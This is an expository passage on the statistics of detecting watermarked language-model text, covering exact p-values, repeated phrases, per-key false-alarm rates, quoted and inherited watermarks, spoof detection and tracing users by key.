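A test has a weaker basis if nobody randomized anything. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, call this a quasi-randomization test and show the difference with data from an Australian hospital. The hospital stopped weekend services such as physiotherapy in six wards, one ward each month, in a random order. Patients tended to stay longer afterwards. Zhang and Zhao compared the average stays with and without weekend services. Shuffling only the order of the wards, which the hospital had randomized, gave a p-value of 0.083. Shuffling the months of admission or the wards that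 patients had visited instead gave 0.0000 to four decimal places. These smaller p-values assume that months and wards are interchangeable, but the wards had different medical specialties.

The tests for hidden data in pictures are also quasi-randomization tests by this definition, because no experimenter drew the cover image at random from a known distribution.

### Testing with other keys

The most direct way to use the randomness of the key is to try other keys. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, compute the text's score with the true key and with M freshly drawn keys. The p-value is

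p = (1 + number of fresh keys that score at least as high as the true key) / (M + 1).

If the text is unmarked, the true key is one of M + 1 random keys, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among their scores. The probability that p ≤ α is therefore at most α. This bound holds for any score, even one whose distribution nobody can calculate.

Estimating the null distribution from fresh keys is slow at low false-alarm rates. With 99 fresh keys the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and an α of one in a million requires at least 999,999 keys. A formula avoids this work, but it has to be correct. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026), which marks the behaviour of AI agents instead of text, uses random keys because an agent's steps tend to match or miss the key together. This gives the score a larger variance than the binomial formula predicts, so using the formula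 would lead to too many false alarms. Scores from wrong keys have the same extra variance, so comparing the true key's score with them remains fair.

Unlike Fisher's experimenter, who draws a new order for each lady, a company may use one key for millions of texts. Gloaguen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately naive watermark that divides the vocabulary into 100 classes at random and flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Averaged over all keys, the false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent. But if the company draws a key that puts the full stop in the first class, its detector flags most human texts. Real schemes reduce this risk by using many tokens, though *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that a single key can still shift the expected share of green tokens slightly, for instance from 0.5 to 0.505.

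### The two working hypotheses

A real key is only a number, and the values computed from it are not truly random. Li and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses in their statistical framework for watermarks (*Annals of Statistics*, 2025). They write ζₜ for the pseudorandom values at position t. For the Gumbel-max watermark, these are the numbers U of all tokens in the vocabulary.

1. **The pseudorandom values behave like independent draws.** The values ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on are independent, all have the same distribution, and ζₜ is independent of the tokens before position t.
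2. **An author without the key cannot follow them.** Given the earlier tokens and pseudorandom values, the author's next token is independent of ζₜ.

Strictly speaking, the first hypothesis is false, because the key and the preceding tokens determine ζₜ. Using it is still justified because the output of a good cryptographic hash function changes unpredictably when the input changes, and no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs from random numbers without the key. This also applies to human text, since the detector computes ζₜ from whatever tokens the text contains.

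The second hypothesis is about the author. Li and colleagues formulate it for people, but argue that it also holds for another language model without the key, which could not reproduce the pseudorandom values either. It doesn't hold for a student who copies out a watermarked answer by hand, because the tokens still depend on the key. A detector that flags the copy has correctly found the watermark.

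Together, the hypotheses describe unmarked text completely, except for the author's choice of words. Let Pₜ(w) be the probability that the author's next token is w, given the text so far. For unmarked text, the joint probability of the token and the pseudorandom values at position t is

Pₜ(w) × (probability of ζₜ).

The second factor is known from the watermark's design, but the first is unknown and changes with every token. A usable test therefore needs a score that does not depend on the first factor.

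### The pivot

A pivot is a quantity that is computed from a token and the pseudorandom values at its position, and that has the same distribution in unmarked text whatever the next-token distribution is. The frequency of the word "therefore" is not a pivot, because some authors use the word more than others.

For the green-list watermark, the pivot is the colour of the token, counted as 1 for green and 0 for red. The author chooses token w with probability Pₜ(w), and independently of this choice, the key makes w green with probability γ. Adding up over the vocabulary gives

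P(green) = Σ Pₜ(w) × γ = γ × Σ Pₜ(w) = γ,

since the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1.

For the Gumbel-max watermark, the pivot is the number U of the token in the text. Each token's U is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is at most r with probability r. For unmarked text this gives

P(U ≤ r) = Σ Pₜ(w) × r = r.

The pivot is therefore also uniform, however predictable the author's words are. Both results hold for any earlier tokens and pseudorandom values, so the pivots at different positions are independent.

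In watermarked text, the next-token distribution does matter, because the Gumbel-max program rarely chooses an unlikely token unless its U is very high. For the chosen token's U, Li and colleagues give the formula

P(U ≤ r) = Σ Pₜ(w) × r^(1/Pₜ(w)).

If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chosen token's U is below ½ only 22 percent of the time in watermarked text, compared with 50 percent in unmarked text. If one token has a probability of 0.99, this rises to 49 percent, and the watermark is nearly undetectable. The unknown probabilities thus affect the test's power but not its false-alarm rate.

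A detector needs a pivot that the watermark shifts in a consistent direction. The pseudorandom values without the token have a known distribution, but it is the same whether or not the text is watermarked.

The detector adds up the pivots, or some function of them, over the text. For long texts, Li and colleagues suggest the threshold

T μ₀ + Φ⁻¹(1 − α) × s₀ √T,

where μ₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of one token's score in unmarked text. This is the threshold that Cogranne and colleagues used for pictures, except that here the mean and standard deviation are known constants. For the green-list count, μ₀ is γ and s₀ is √(γ(1 − γ)), and for Aaronson's score both are 1.

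### Exact p-values for the two watermarks

The threshold above still relies on the normal approximation. Fernandez and colleagues replaced it with the exact distributions of both scores.

For the green-list watermark, the p-value of a text with s green tokens is the binomial probability of s or more:

p = Σ C(T, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)^(T − k), summed from k = s to T.

C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of T. Statistical software computes the sum directly as I_γ(s, T − s + 1), the regularized incomplete beta function. (Fernandez and colleagues label it as the probability of a score above s, but the formula includes s itself, as a p-value should.)

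For the Gumbel-max watermark, each token contributes −ln(1 − U). This exceeds x when U exceeds 1 − e^(−x), which for a uniform U has probability e^(−x). Each contribution therefore follows the exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of T independent contributions of this kind follows the Gamma(T, 1) distribution, whose mean and variance are both T. The p-value of a score s is

p = Γ(T, s)/Γ(T) = e^(−s) × (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(T−1)/(T − 1)!).

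If a text has only two tokens, both with U = 0.9, each contributes −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, to s. The total is about 4.61, and the p-value is 0.01 × 5.61, or about 0.056, so two high values in a row are not yet convincing evidence of a watermark.

The gamma score is continuous, so a threshold can give a false-alarm rate of exactly α. The green-list count takes only whole values, so its best threshold usually gives a rate somewhat below α. Later watermarks have kept the gamma distribution. *TextSeal*, which extends the Gumbel-max scheme, uses the same p-value formula for its basic score. *Permute-and-Flip* (2024) selects tokens by a different rule and sums −ln(r) over the text, where r is each token's pseudorandom number. This score has the same gamma distribution in unmarked text, as long as no context window repeats.

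### An example with 200 tokens

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, with γ = 0.25 and a false-alarm rate α of one in a million. Unmarked text contains 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.12. Under the normal approximation, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, or 79.1, so the detector would declare a watermark at 80 or more green tokens.

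The binomial formula gives a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ for 80 or more, over twice the permitted rate, and 1.08 × 10⁻⁶ for 81 or more, which is still slightly too high. The correct threshold is 82, with a false-alarm rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. A company that checked ten million unmarked texts of this length should expect about 22 false alarms with the normal threshold of 80 and 5 with the correct one.

| Intended α | Normal threshold | True false-alarm rate there | Correct threshold |
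|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65 | 0.0103 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 69 | 0.0017 | 71 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 73 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 75 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 80 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 82 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 85 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 87 |

If each token in marked text is green with probability ½, using the correct threshold of 82 instead of 80 reduces the share of marked texts the test detects only slightly, from 99.8 to 99.6 percent.

The error is larger for the Gumbel-max score. For 200 tokens, the normal approximation gives a threshold of 267.2, where the true false-alarm rate is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. The correct threshold is about 274.6.

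### Why the normal approximation fails at low rates

The central limit theorem concerns the absolute difference between the normal and exact probabilities. The Berry-Esseen theorem shows that this difference is less than 0.05 in the 200-token example. That bound is too loose to be useful for a probability of one in a million.

The actual errors are much smaller than the guarantee, but they matter more at low rates. For 65 or more green tokens, the normal approximation gives 0.0072, while the true probability is 0.0103. For 80 or more, it gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, while the true probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The absolute error falls from 0.003 to less than 0.000002, but the ratio of the true probability to the approximation rises from 1.4 to 4.6. Mathematicians study this ratio separately, in results called Cramér-type moderate deviations, as *Cramér-type moderate deviation of normal approximation for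 unbounded exchangeable pairs* (2019) explains.

Most of the error comes from skewness. With γ = 0.25, the count can lie up to 150 above its mean but only 50 below it, so its upper tail is longer than the symmetric normal curve's. If κ is the skewness and the threshold is z standard deviations above the mean, the true tail probability is roughly e^(κz³/6) times the normal one. In this example κ is 0.08, so the factor is about 1.2 at z = 2.33 (the threshold for α = 0.01) and 4.3 at z = 4.75. Skewness is inversely proportional to the square root of the text's length, so even with 2,000 tokens the factor at z = 4.75 is about 1.6.

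With γ = 0.5 the count has a symmetric distribution, and the normal approximation works much better. For 200 tokens and α = 10⁻⁶, it gives a threshold of 134, where the exact false-alarm rate is 8.7 × 10⁻⁷. *WaterSeeker* (2024), a method for finding watermarked passages in long documents, uses the normal approximation with a z-score threshold of 4.75 for segments of at least 200 tokens and the binomial distribution for shorter ones. At 200 tokens, this rule keeps the false-alarm rate below 10⁻⁶ for γ = 0.5 but not for γ = 0.25.

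Measurements on text also show the problem. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 on short texts required a threshold close to 4 standard deviations instead of the theoretical 3.09. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the normal approximation led to more false alarms than predicted. There is little reason to use the approximation for either watermark, since a computer can evaluate the exact formulas in no noticeable time. However, the exact formulas do not solve the problem of repeated phrases, because they also assume independence.

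### What the pivot costs

The pivot reduces each position to a single number and discards the rest, including the pseudorandom values of the tokens the author did not choose.

In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, the Gumbel-max program chose the second one. If the third appears in the text instead, someone who knew all the probabilities and U values could tell that the program did not choose it. But the detector uses only the pivot, 0.7, which adds 1.20 to the score. This is above the average of 1 for unmarked text, so the detector counts the token as slight evidence for a watermark.

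With all the information, the likelihood ratio is simple. For unedited text, it is zero if any token differs from the one the program would have chosen, and 1 divided by the product of the tokens' probabilities if they all agree. For ten matching tokens with a probability of ½ each, the ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and unmarked text would match the key at all ten only once in 1,024 times. The gamma test gives much weaker evidence from the same ten tokens. Their expected score under the watermark is 15, which has a p-value of 0.07.

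The detector usually cannot compute this ratio, even with access to the model, because it lacks the prompt. Li and colleagues accept the loss of information in exchange for a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Choosing a better function of the pivot recovers some of the lost power and preserves the guarantee.

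## When real text breaks the false-alarm guarantee

The exact p-values for the green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks assume that the key supplies fresh pseudorandom values for every token and that the author's words are independent of the key. Ordinary writing often violates the first assumption because people repeat themselves. The second assumption fails when an author quotes or imitates watermarked text. Even when both hold, the guarantee averages over all possible keys, but a company may use a single key for years.

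### Repeated phrases

If the same context window occurs twice in a text, the key gives the same pseudorandom values both times, which researchers call a pseudorandom collision. If the same token also follows the window both times, its pivot is the same too, so the detector counts the same chance value twice.

Suppose an unmarked text of 100 tokens contains a list of 20 items, each starting with a line break and a hyphen. The context window is one token wide, and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. The hyphen follows a line break 20 times, so it is green every time or red every time. No other pair of adjacent tokens repeats.

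For a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the binomial formula sets the threshold at 36 green tokens. With probability 1/4, the key makes the hyphen after a line break green. All 20 hyphens are then green, along with about 20 other tokens. A total of 40 would give a p-value of about 0.0007, and the text reaches the threshold 88 percent of the time. If the hyphen is red, the text almost never reaches the threshold. The true false-alarm rate for this text is therefore about 22 percent.

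The expected score is still 25, but the scores spread more widely around it. If the i-th distinct pair of context and token appears nᵢ times, the variance of the total score is s₀² Σ nᵢ², while the formula assumes s₀² T. In the example, Σ nᵢ² = 80 + 20² = 480 and T = 100, so the standard deviation is 2.2 times what the formula assumes. The same factor applies to the Gumbel-max score.

Repetition is also common outside lists. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from literature, such as Antony's refrain in *Julius Caesar* that "Brutus is an honourable man". If a writer repeats a six-token phrase after different words, five of the repeated tokens collide with the original when the context window is one token wide, but only two when it is four tokens wide. Collisions are also more frequent where a model is nearly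 certain of the next token, as in code.

### A million tests on Wikipedia

Until 2023, researchers had checked false-alarm rates on only about 500 unmarked texts. Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages and tested each with 10 keys, which gave a million results for each watermark at each width of the context window.

With the normal approximation, the observed false-alarm rates were far above the nominal ones. Wider windows reduced the gap, but reliable p-values would have required windows much wider than eight tokens, and editing easily damages a watermark with such a window. The exact binomial and gamma formulas also reduced the gap but did not close it. With a window of two tokens and γ = 1/4, one ordinary text, a short article about a genus of insects that contained a long run of line breaks, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

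The researchers then tried two rules for discarding repeats. A detector can skip a token whenever its context window has occurred before, or only when the same token has also followed that window before. They preferred the second rule, which scores each pair of context window and token once, because it keeps more tokens and so detects more watermarked texts. In the list example, the detector would count the hyphen once and apply the binomial formula to 81 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already described the second rule but had not measured its effect.

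Scoring each pair once made the observed rates match the theory for every window width except zero, where the observed rate remained slightly too high. At width zero, the program uses no context and each token keeps the same pseudorandom values throughout. The experiment is convincing for moderate false-alarm rates, but a million results are too few to confirm a rate of one in a million.

A detector can also keep the repeats if it computes the p-value using fresh keys instead of a formula, as in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*.

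### Minimal units

Cai and colleagues worked out which tokens a detector can treat as independent when a text contains repeats. They group positions with the same context window, then divide each group by token. A minimal unit is the smallest set of positions whose pivots are independent of all pivots outside it.

For the Gumbel-max watermark, a minimal unit consists of the positions with the same window and the same token. The key gives each token in the vocabulary its own independent number U, so if "and" and "but" both follow the same window, their pivots are unrelated. Within a unit, all pivots are equal, so the detector needs only one.

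The paper then looks for the score that misses the fewest watermarked texts in the worst case, when the tester knows only that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ. When such a score exists, it uses one pivot per minimal unit. The number of repeats affects a unit's weight only when Δ is small. A unit of k repeats then has a weight proportional to k/(k − 1), so a phrase that appears ten times counts for less than one that appears twice. For some intermediate values of Δ, no single worst case exists and the theory gives no formula for the best score. Still, the result largely justifies the rule that Fernandez and colleagues found by experiment.

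The inverse-transform watermark needs more than this rule. Its key supplies a random order of the vocabulary and one number U between 0 and 1 for each context window. The program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in that order and picks the token whose stretch contains U. The detector scales the token's place in the order to run from 0 to 1 and measures its distance from U, which tends to be small in watermarked text.

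If two different tokens follow the same window, both distances depend on the same U. When U is near ½, neither distance can be much more than ½, but when U is near 0 or 1, both can be large. In unmarked text, the two distances have a correlation of 0.1. Discarding exact repeats does no harm here either, but the remaining pivots are still not independent. The smallest unit the test can score separately is therefore the whole group of positions with the same window, and the best rule scores the group's different tokens together by the likelihood ratio of their joint distribution. The tester can find the threshold by simulation, because the pattern of repeats is visible in the text.

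In several experiments, ignoring repeats raised the false-alarm rate above its nominal level. In one, the language model OPT-1.3B wrote 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, without a watermark and at a setting that makes its output very predictable. Existing detectors exceeded their nominal false-alarm rate of 0.05 on these texts. In synthetic data with 15 to 20 percent repetition, a nominal rate of 0.01 rose to about 0.03. If the scores are roughly normal, the extra spread in scores behind that increase would also raise a nominal rate of 0.05 to about 0.09.

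After removing repeats, Cai and colleagues measured false-alarm rates between 0.006 and 0.014 on 2,000 human-written news texts, for a nominal rate of 0.01. Deviations of this size are expected by chance with 2,000 texts. In the synthetic data, removing repeats reduced power little or not at all, and sometimes increased it.

### One key for every text

Scoring each pair once makes the p-value correct for any fixed text and a random key. But a company draws one key and tests many texts with it, so the false-alarm rate that matters to writers is the share of unmarked texts that this particular key flags.

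*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a test marginally valid if its false-alarm rate, averaged over all keys, is at most α, and conditionally valid if the rate is at most α for every key. The naive watermark from the earlier example, which checks only a text's last token, is marginally but not conditionally valid.

The false-alarm rate differs between keys because texts share words. Under a fixed key, each pair of context and token has the same colour in every text. If a common phrase happens to be green, it raises the score of every text that contains it.

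The worst case is a watermark without a context window, which uses a single green list for every position in every text. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* proposes this design because it is provably twice as robust to edits as the original green-list watermark. The paper's error guarantees improve as texts become longer and more diverse.

For example, suppose half the vocabulary is green and each text contains 130 different tokens, each scored once. Thirty of them, such as "the" and the comma, appear in every text, while the other 100 vary so much between texts that their colours behave like coin tosses. For α = 0.01, the binomial formula gives a threshold of 79 green tokens.

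| Green tokens among the 30 common ones | False-alarm rate of the key |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.044 |

About one key in twenty makes 20 or more of the common tokens green. Such a key flags at least four times as many unmarked texts as intended, although the average false-alarm rate over all keys is below 1 percent. This may also explain the slight excess of false alarms that Fernandez and colleagues found without a context window, since ten keys are too few to average out such differences.

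Wider windows reduce the problem, because texts have fewer long phrases in common. But even a small bias matters in long texts. If a key raises the expected share of green tokens in unmarked text from 0.5 to 0.505, the standardized score rises by 0.01 × √T. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the true rate is about 2 percent for texts of 715 tokens, 9 percent for 10,000 tokens and 80 percent for 100,000 tokens.

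### How much real keys differ

Dao and colleagues measured the false-alarm rates of 1,000 keys for several text and image watermarks. For the green-list watermark, they scored each pair of context and token once and used the exact binomial formula, so neither repeats within a text nor the normal approximation can explain their results. At a nominal rate of 1 percent, many keys still had rates above 1.5 percent. On Python code, some had rates several times the nominal one. The highest rates across all the watermarks exceeded 40 percent.

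One of the watermarks was textGrain, which OpenAI offers to developers who use its models and has introduced in its coding tool Codex in the European Union. Since OpenAI's detector is not public, the researchers rebuilt it from the technical report. The rebuilt detector's false-alarm rate, averaged over keys, stayed near 1 percent, but the rate for some keys was well above that. For SynthID, the average itself changed with the kind of text, and on Python code the rate exceeded the nominal rate for every key. SynthID's detector takes its threshold from sample texts, which can differ from the texts it later tests.

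Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for tests that are valid on average over keys. The tester chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α′ for the deployed key and an acceptable probability δ of drawing a key that exceeds it. The detector then flags a text only if its p-value is at most α′ × δ.

Averaged over all keys, the false-alarm rate is now at most α′ × δ. At most a share δ of the keys can have rates above α′, because a larger share would by itself push the average above α′ × δ. For a total error of 0.01, the tester can set both α′ and δ to 0.005, which lowers the p-value threshold to 0.000025.

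In the earlier example of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, this raises the threshold from 66 to 77 green tokens. The power remains above 99.9 percent if watermarked tokens are green with probability 0.5, but it falls from about 98 to about 69 percent if the watermark is weaker and that probability is 0.4. Dao and colleagues report that the stricter threshold restored control of the false-alarm rate for all the watermarks it applies to, with a small loss of power for most of them. It does not apply to watermarks whose thresholds are learned from sample texts, because those thresholds are not valid on average for every kind of text.

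### Choosing and checking a key

A company can also look for a good key before deploying one. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* tried 50 keys for each combination of watermark and tokenizer, picked the key whose p-values on unmarked texts were closest to uniform, and then confirmed its false-alarm rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, which averaged 715 tokens and ran up to about 100,000. This check only shows that a key is good for the kind of text it was tested on, because a phrase that is rare on Wikipedia may be common in contracts or computer code.

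Another option is to set a separate threshold for the deployed key. *DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a watermark embedded in the meaning of short passages, designed for language models that do not write from left to right. The detector compares a text's score with the scores of 10,000 unmarked web texts of similar length under the same key.

They checked the resulting false-alarm rates for 100 keys with two language models' tokenizers.

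| Nominal rate | Model | Average over 100 keys | Highest of 100 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | LLaDA-8B | 0.61% | 0.96% |
| 1% | Dream | 0.63% | 0.98% |

At a nominal rate of 5 percent, the averages were 3.28 and 3.23 percent, and again no key exceeded the limit. The rates are lower than nominal at least partly because the detector tries 26 ways of dividing the text into passages and corrects cautiously for this. At the 1 percent level, the standard deviation between keys was 0.12 percentage points, compared with about 0.08 expected from random variation in 10,000 test texts alone.

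These results show that setting a separate threshold for each key can nearly eliminate the differences between keys. However, the texts used to set the thresholds came from the same collection as the texts used to check them. Dao and colleagues' results on Python code show what can happen with other material.

A key that meets the false-alarm limit can still look bad by chance. If its true false-alarm rate is exactly 1 percent, a check on 1,000 texts gives more than the expected ten false alarms about 42 percent of the time. In *AutoMark*, Gloaguen and colleagues therefore count a key as bad only if its false alarms exceed a higher cut-off. With a cut-off of 21, for example, a key that meets the 1 percent limit would be counted less than 0.2 percent of the time. They then test whether more keys exceed the cut-off than chance and a small permitted share of bad keys can explain.

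### Quoted watermarks

All these methods assume that the author's choice of words is independent of the key. A person who quotes a watermarked chatbot breaks this assumption, even if they don't have the key and don't mean to deceive anyone.

Suppose a student writes an essay of 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are a quotation from a chatbot. Tokens in the quotation are green with probability ½ and all others with probability ¼. The expected number of green tokens is 275, compared with 250 for an essay of the same length with no quotation. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.001, the detector flags such an essay about 9 percent of the time.

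If a detector flags a student's essay because it quotes watermarked chatbot text, the detector has made no statistical error, since the null hypothesis that the essay contains no watermarked text is false. The flag is a false alarm only if it is taken to mean that a chatbot wrote the essay. A teacher can remove passages in quotation marks before running the test, but this does not help if the student has adopted a chatbot's phrases without marking them as quotations.

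### Inherited watermarks

A language model trained on watermarked text can learn to prefer tokens that are green after certain contexts. Its own output then carries a weak version of the watermark, an effect researchers call radioactivity. In this case, Li and colleagues' argument that another model without the key could not reproduce the pseudorandom values fails. Radioactivity also has legitimate uses, such as checking whether a company trained a model on copyrighted documents that the owner had rephrased with a watermark.

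A weak trace affects the test much more in a large sample of text. Suppose an inherited watermark raises the share of green tokens from 0.25 to 0.27. For a text of 200 tokens, this raises the false-alarm rate from a nominal 0.001 to about 0.005. In 100,000 tokens of the model's output, the green-token count is more than 14 standard deviations above the count expected by chance. An owner can therefore detect the trace in a large sample, even though the test does not flag most individual texts from the model.

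When a detector flags text from a model trained on watermarked output, the text's connection to the key is real, but the detector cannot distinguish it from text written by the watermarked model itself. Someone who never used the watermarked model could therefore be accused of using it.

### Testing for forged watermarks

Someone without the key may also deliberately produce text that the detector flags. Such a forgery can damage the reputation of the company whose model appears to have written it and, if the watermark encodes a customer's identity, incriminate that customer. The false-alarm rate α does not cover forgeries, because it applies only to text that is independent of the key, and a forger chooses words that depend on it.

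*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that a company can apply to text its detector has already flagged. Its null hypothesis is that the text is genuinely watermarked, so a false alarm means calling a genuine text forged.

The test relies on a forger having only partial knowledge of the green lists. The forger is likely to know the lists better for common phrases than for rare ones, so forged text tends to have a higher share of green tokens in common phrases. The real watermarking program uses the key, so it finds the green list equally well for both.

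The test therefore measures the correlation between each token's colour and how common its phrase is. It estimates how common a phrase is from C4, a large collection of web text, and uses ranks to limit the influence of extreme values. It ignores repeated contexts for the same reason an ordinary detector does.

The correlation multiplied by √T approximately follows a standard normal distribution if colour and frequency are independent in genuine text, but often they are not. Where only one word fits, the phrase is likely to be common, and the watermark can hardly influence the choice of token. Genuine text is therefore less green in such phrases, by an amount that depends on the text.

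To correct for it, the company gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text and has it write a watermarked continuation as long as the rest. The company then computes the correlation for both versions. If the suspicious text is genuine, both correlations should have the same expected value, and their difference, divided by its standard deviation, should follow a standard normal distribution. Unlike an ordinary watermark test, this one needs access to the model, because the key's randomness alone does not determine the null distribution.

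Gloaguen and colleagues tested the method on forgeries from two published attacks, here called A and B. The table shows the share of forgeries detected at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Attack and context window | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 token | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| A, 2 tokens | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| A, 3 tokens | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
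| B, 1 token | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| B, 2 tokens | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The watermark with a window of three tokens had a boost δ of 4 instead of 2, so its row is not directly comparable with the others. The measured false-alarm rate was at most 1 percent in all these cases. At a nominal rate of 5 percent, it ranged from 3 to 7 percent. Each setting had only about 330 samples of 3,000 tokens, so chance could explain the higher values.

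Reliable detection takes 2,000 to 3,000 tokens in most of these settings, which is longer than many student essays. The company can combine several texts if it knows they come from the same source. The test has no guaranteed power, and the researchers expect that forgers might adapt their methods to avoid leaving this pattern. If the key has leaked, forged text is nearly indistinguishable from genuine watermarked text.

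## Testing many keys, passages and documents

The false-alarm rate α applies to a single test, with one key and one text chosen in advance. But a company may try every customer's key on a text, look for a marked passage in a long report, or repeat the test after every new token. Each extra test is another chance for a false alarm, so the threshold must be stricter when a company runs many tests.

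### A key for each user

If a company gives each user a separate key, the watermark can also show who generated a text. To trace a text, the company tests it with all M keys and picks the user whose key gives the lowest p-value.

In unmarked text, a p-value exceeds p with probability 1 − p, or slightly more if the score is a count. If the keys are independent, all M p-values exceed p with probability (1 − p)^M. Fernandez and colleagues therefore give the p-value of the whole search as

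1 − (1 − p)^M,

where p is the lowest of the M p-values. For small p this is about M × p. With 10,000 keys, a lowest p-value of one in a million gives an overall p-value of only about 0.01.

To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10⁻⁶ with 10,000 keys, each key must be tested at level 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(1/10,000), or about 10⁻¹⁰. In the earlier example of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, this raises the threshold from 82 to 93 green tokens. If marked tokens are green with probability ½, the power falls from 99.6 to about 86 percent.

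Fernandez and colleagues generate one list of pseudorandom values per context window and shift it by a different number of places for each user. The detector can then compute all the scores together, which avoids the slow step of generating 10,000 sets of values for each token.

The researchers tested tracing with 1,000 simulated users, who each generated 100 texts with the chat model Guanaco-7B. The unedited texts averaged 149 tokens. The researchers simulated more users by adding keys that had no texts. The table shows the share of texts that the detector traced to the right user at two overall false-alarm rates.

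| Users | Gumbel-max, 10⁻³ | Green-list, 10⁻³ | Gumbel-max, 10⁻⁶ | Green-list, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 77% | 56% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 73% | 51% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 68% | 46% | 55% |

With ten users and a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶, the figures were 61 and 69 percent. These nearly match the results for 10,000 users at 10⁻³, because both require a level of 10⁻⁷ per key. Accuracy depends mainly on α/M, and each tenfold increase in users lowers it by about five percentage points.

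The failures were missed detections. At a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶, the detector never attributed a flagged text to the wrong user, because another user's key would have needed a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ by chance.

### The limit for many messages

A user's identity is one example of a message that a watermark can carry. Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, determined how well any distortion-free watermark with M possible messages can perform. They require that the detector find a message in unmarked text with probability at most α, whatever the distribution of that text. The lowest achievable missed-detection rate for the worst-off message is then

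1 − Σ min(α/M, P(x)), summed over all texts x,

where P(x) is the probability that the model writes x. Recovering the wrong message also counts as a miss.

Someone without the key might write any text x, so for each x, at most a share α of the keys may lead the detector to find a message. This share must be split among the M messages. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves that an equal split, α/M each, is best for the message least likely to be recovered correctly. The probability that the model writes x and the detector recovers the right message from it is then at most the smaller of α/M and P(x), the probability that the model writes x.

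Suppose a model chooses among 1,000 equally likely replies, α is 0.01, and M is the number of messages. With one message, α/M is 0.01, which is larger than each reply's probability of 0.001, so the best watermark misses nothing. With 100 messages, α/M falls to 0.0001. Summed over the 1,000 replies, this limits the detection rate to 0.1, so even the best watermark misses 90 percent of watermarked replies.

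For 10,000 users and α = 10⁻⁶, a watermark can avoid all misses only if every reply has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. A reply of 34 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely options, meets this condition. For a single message, 20 such tokens are enough.

Earlier researchers had proved that no watermark can beat this limit and proposed one they believed reached it. Huang and colleagues showed that this watermark falls short and constructed two that reach the limit. Neither is practical yet, because even for two messages and a single token from GPT-2's vocabulary, the smaller construction needs about 2.5 billion key values. The theorem also does not cover edited text.

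Practical schemes often protect the message's bits with an error-correcting code. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *CORE-BREW*, warn that false alarms increase if the detector accepts any message it can decode. For example, one standard code stores a 16-bit message in 31 bits and corrects up to three wrong bits. A random string of 31 bits decodes to some message about 15 percent of the time, but to one particular message only about twice in a million. Their detector therefore accepts a block only if it decodes to the codeword that the key designates for that block.

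### Searching a long document

If only one paragraph of a long document comes from a watermarked model, the unmarked text around it can hide the signal. The detector can test passages separately, but a 10,000-token document contains about 50 million possible passages.

*Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) limits the search to a set of intervals whose number grows in proportion to the document's length. Every marked passage contains one of these intervals that is at least a quarter as long as the passage. The overall false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the rates for the intervals, so testing each of 10,000 intervals at a level of 10⁻⁷ keeps the overall rate at or below 0.001.

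*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) begins with even fewer tests by dividing a text of n tokens into blocks of √n tokens. It sets its threshold from the distribution of the highest block score in unmarked text. A document of 10,000 tokens has 100 blocks, so an overall false-alarm rate of 0.01 allows a rate of about 10⁻⁴ per block.

The key holder can also account for the search by repeating all of it with fresh keys. Li, Li and Zhang do this in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, using the highest score of any short window as the test score. The p-value is valid however many windows the search covers and however much they overlap, because a p-value from fresh keys is valid for any score.

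Some watermarks use pseudorandom values that depend on a token's position. A passage may have moved since the model wrote it, so the detector compares every window of the text with every window of the key sequence. With 500 tokens, 500 key values and windows of length 20, it makes more than 231,000 comparisons, and a single p-value covers them all.

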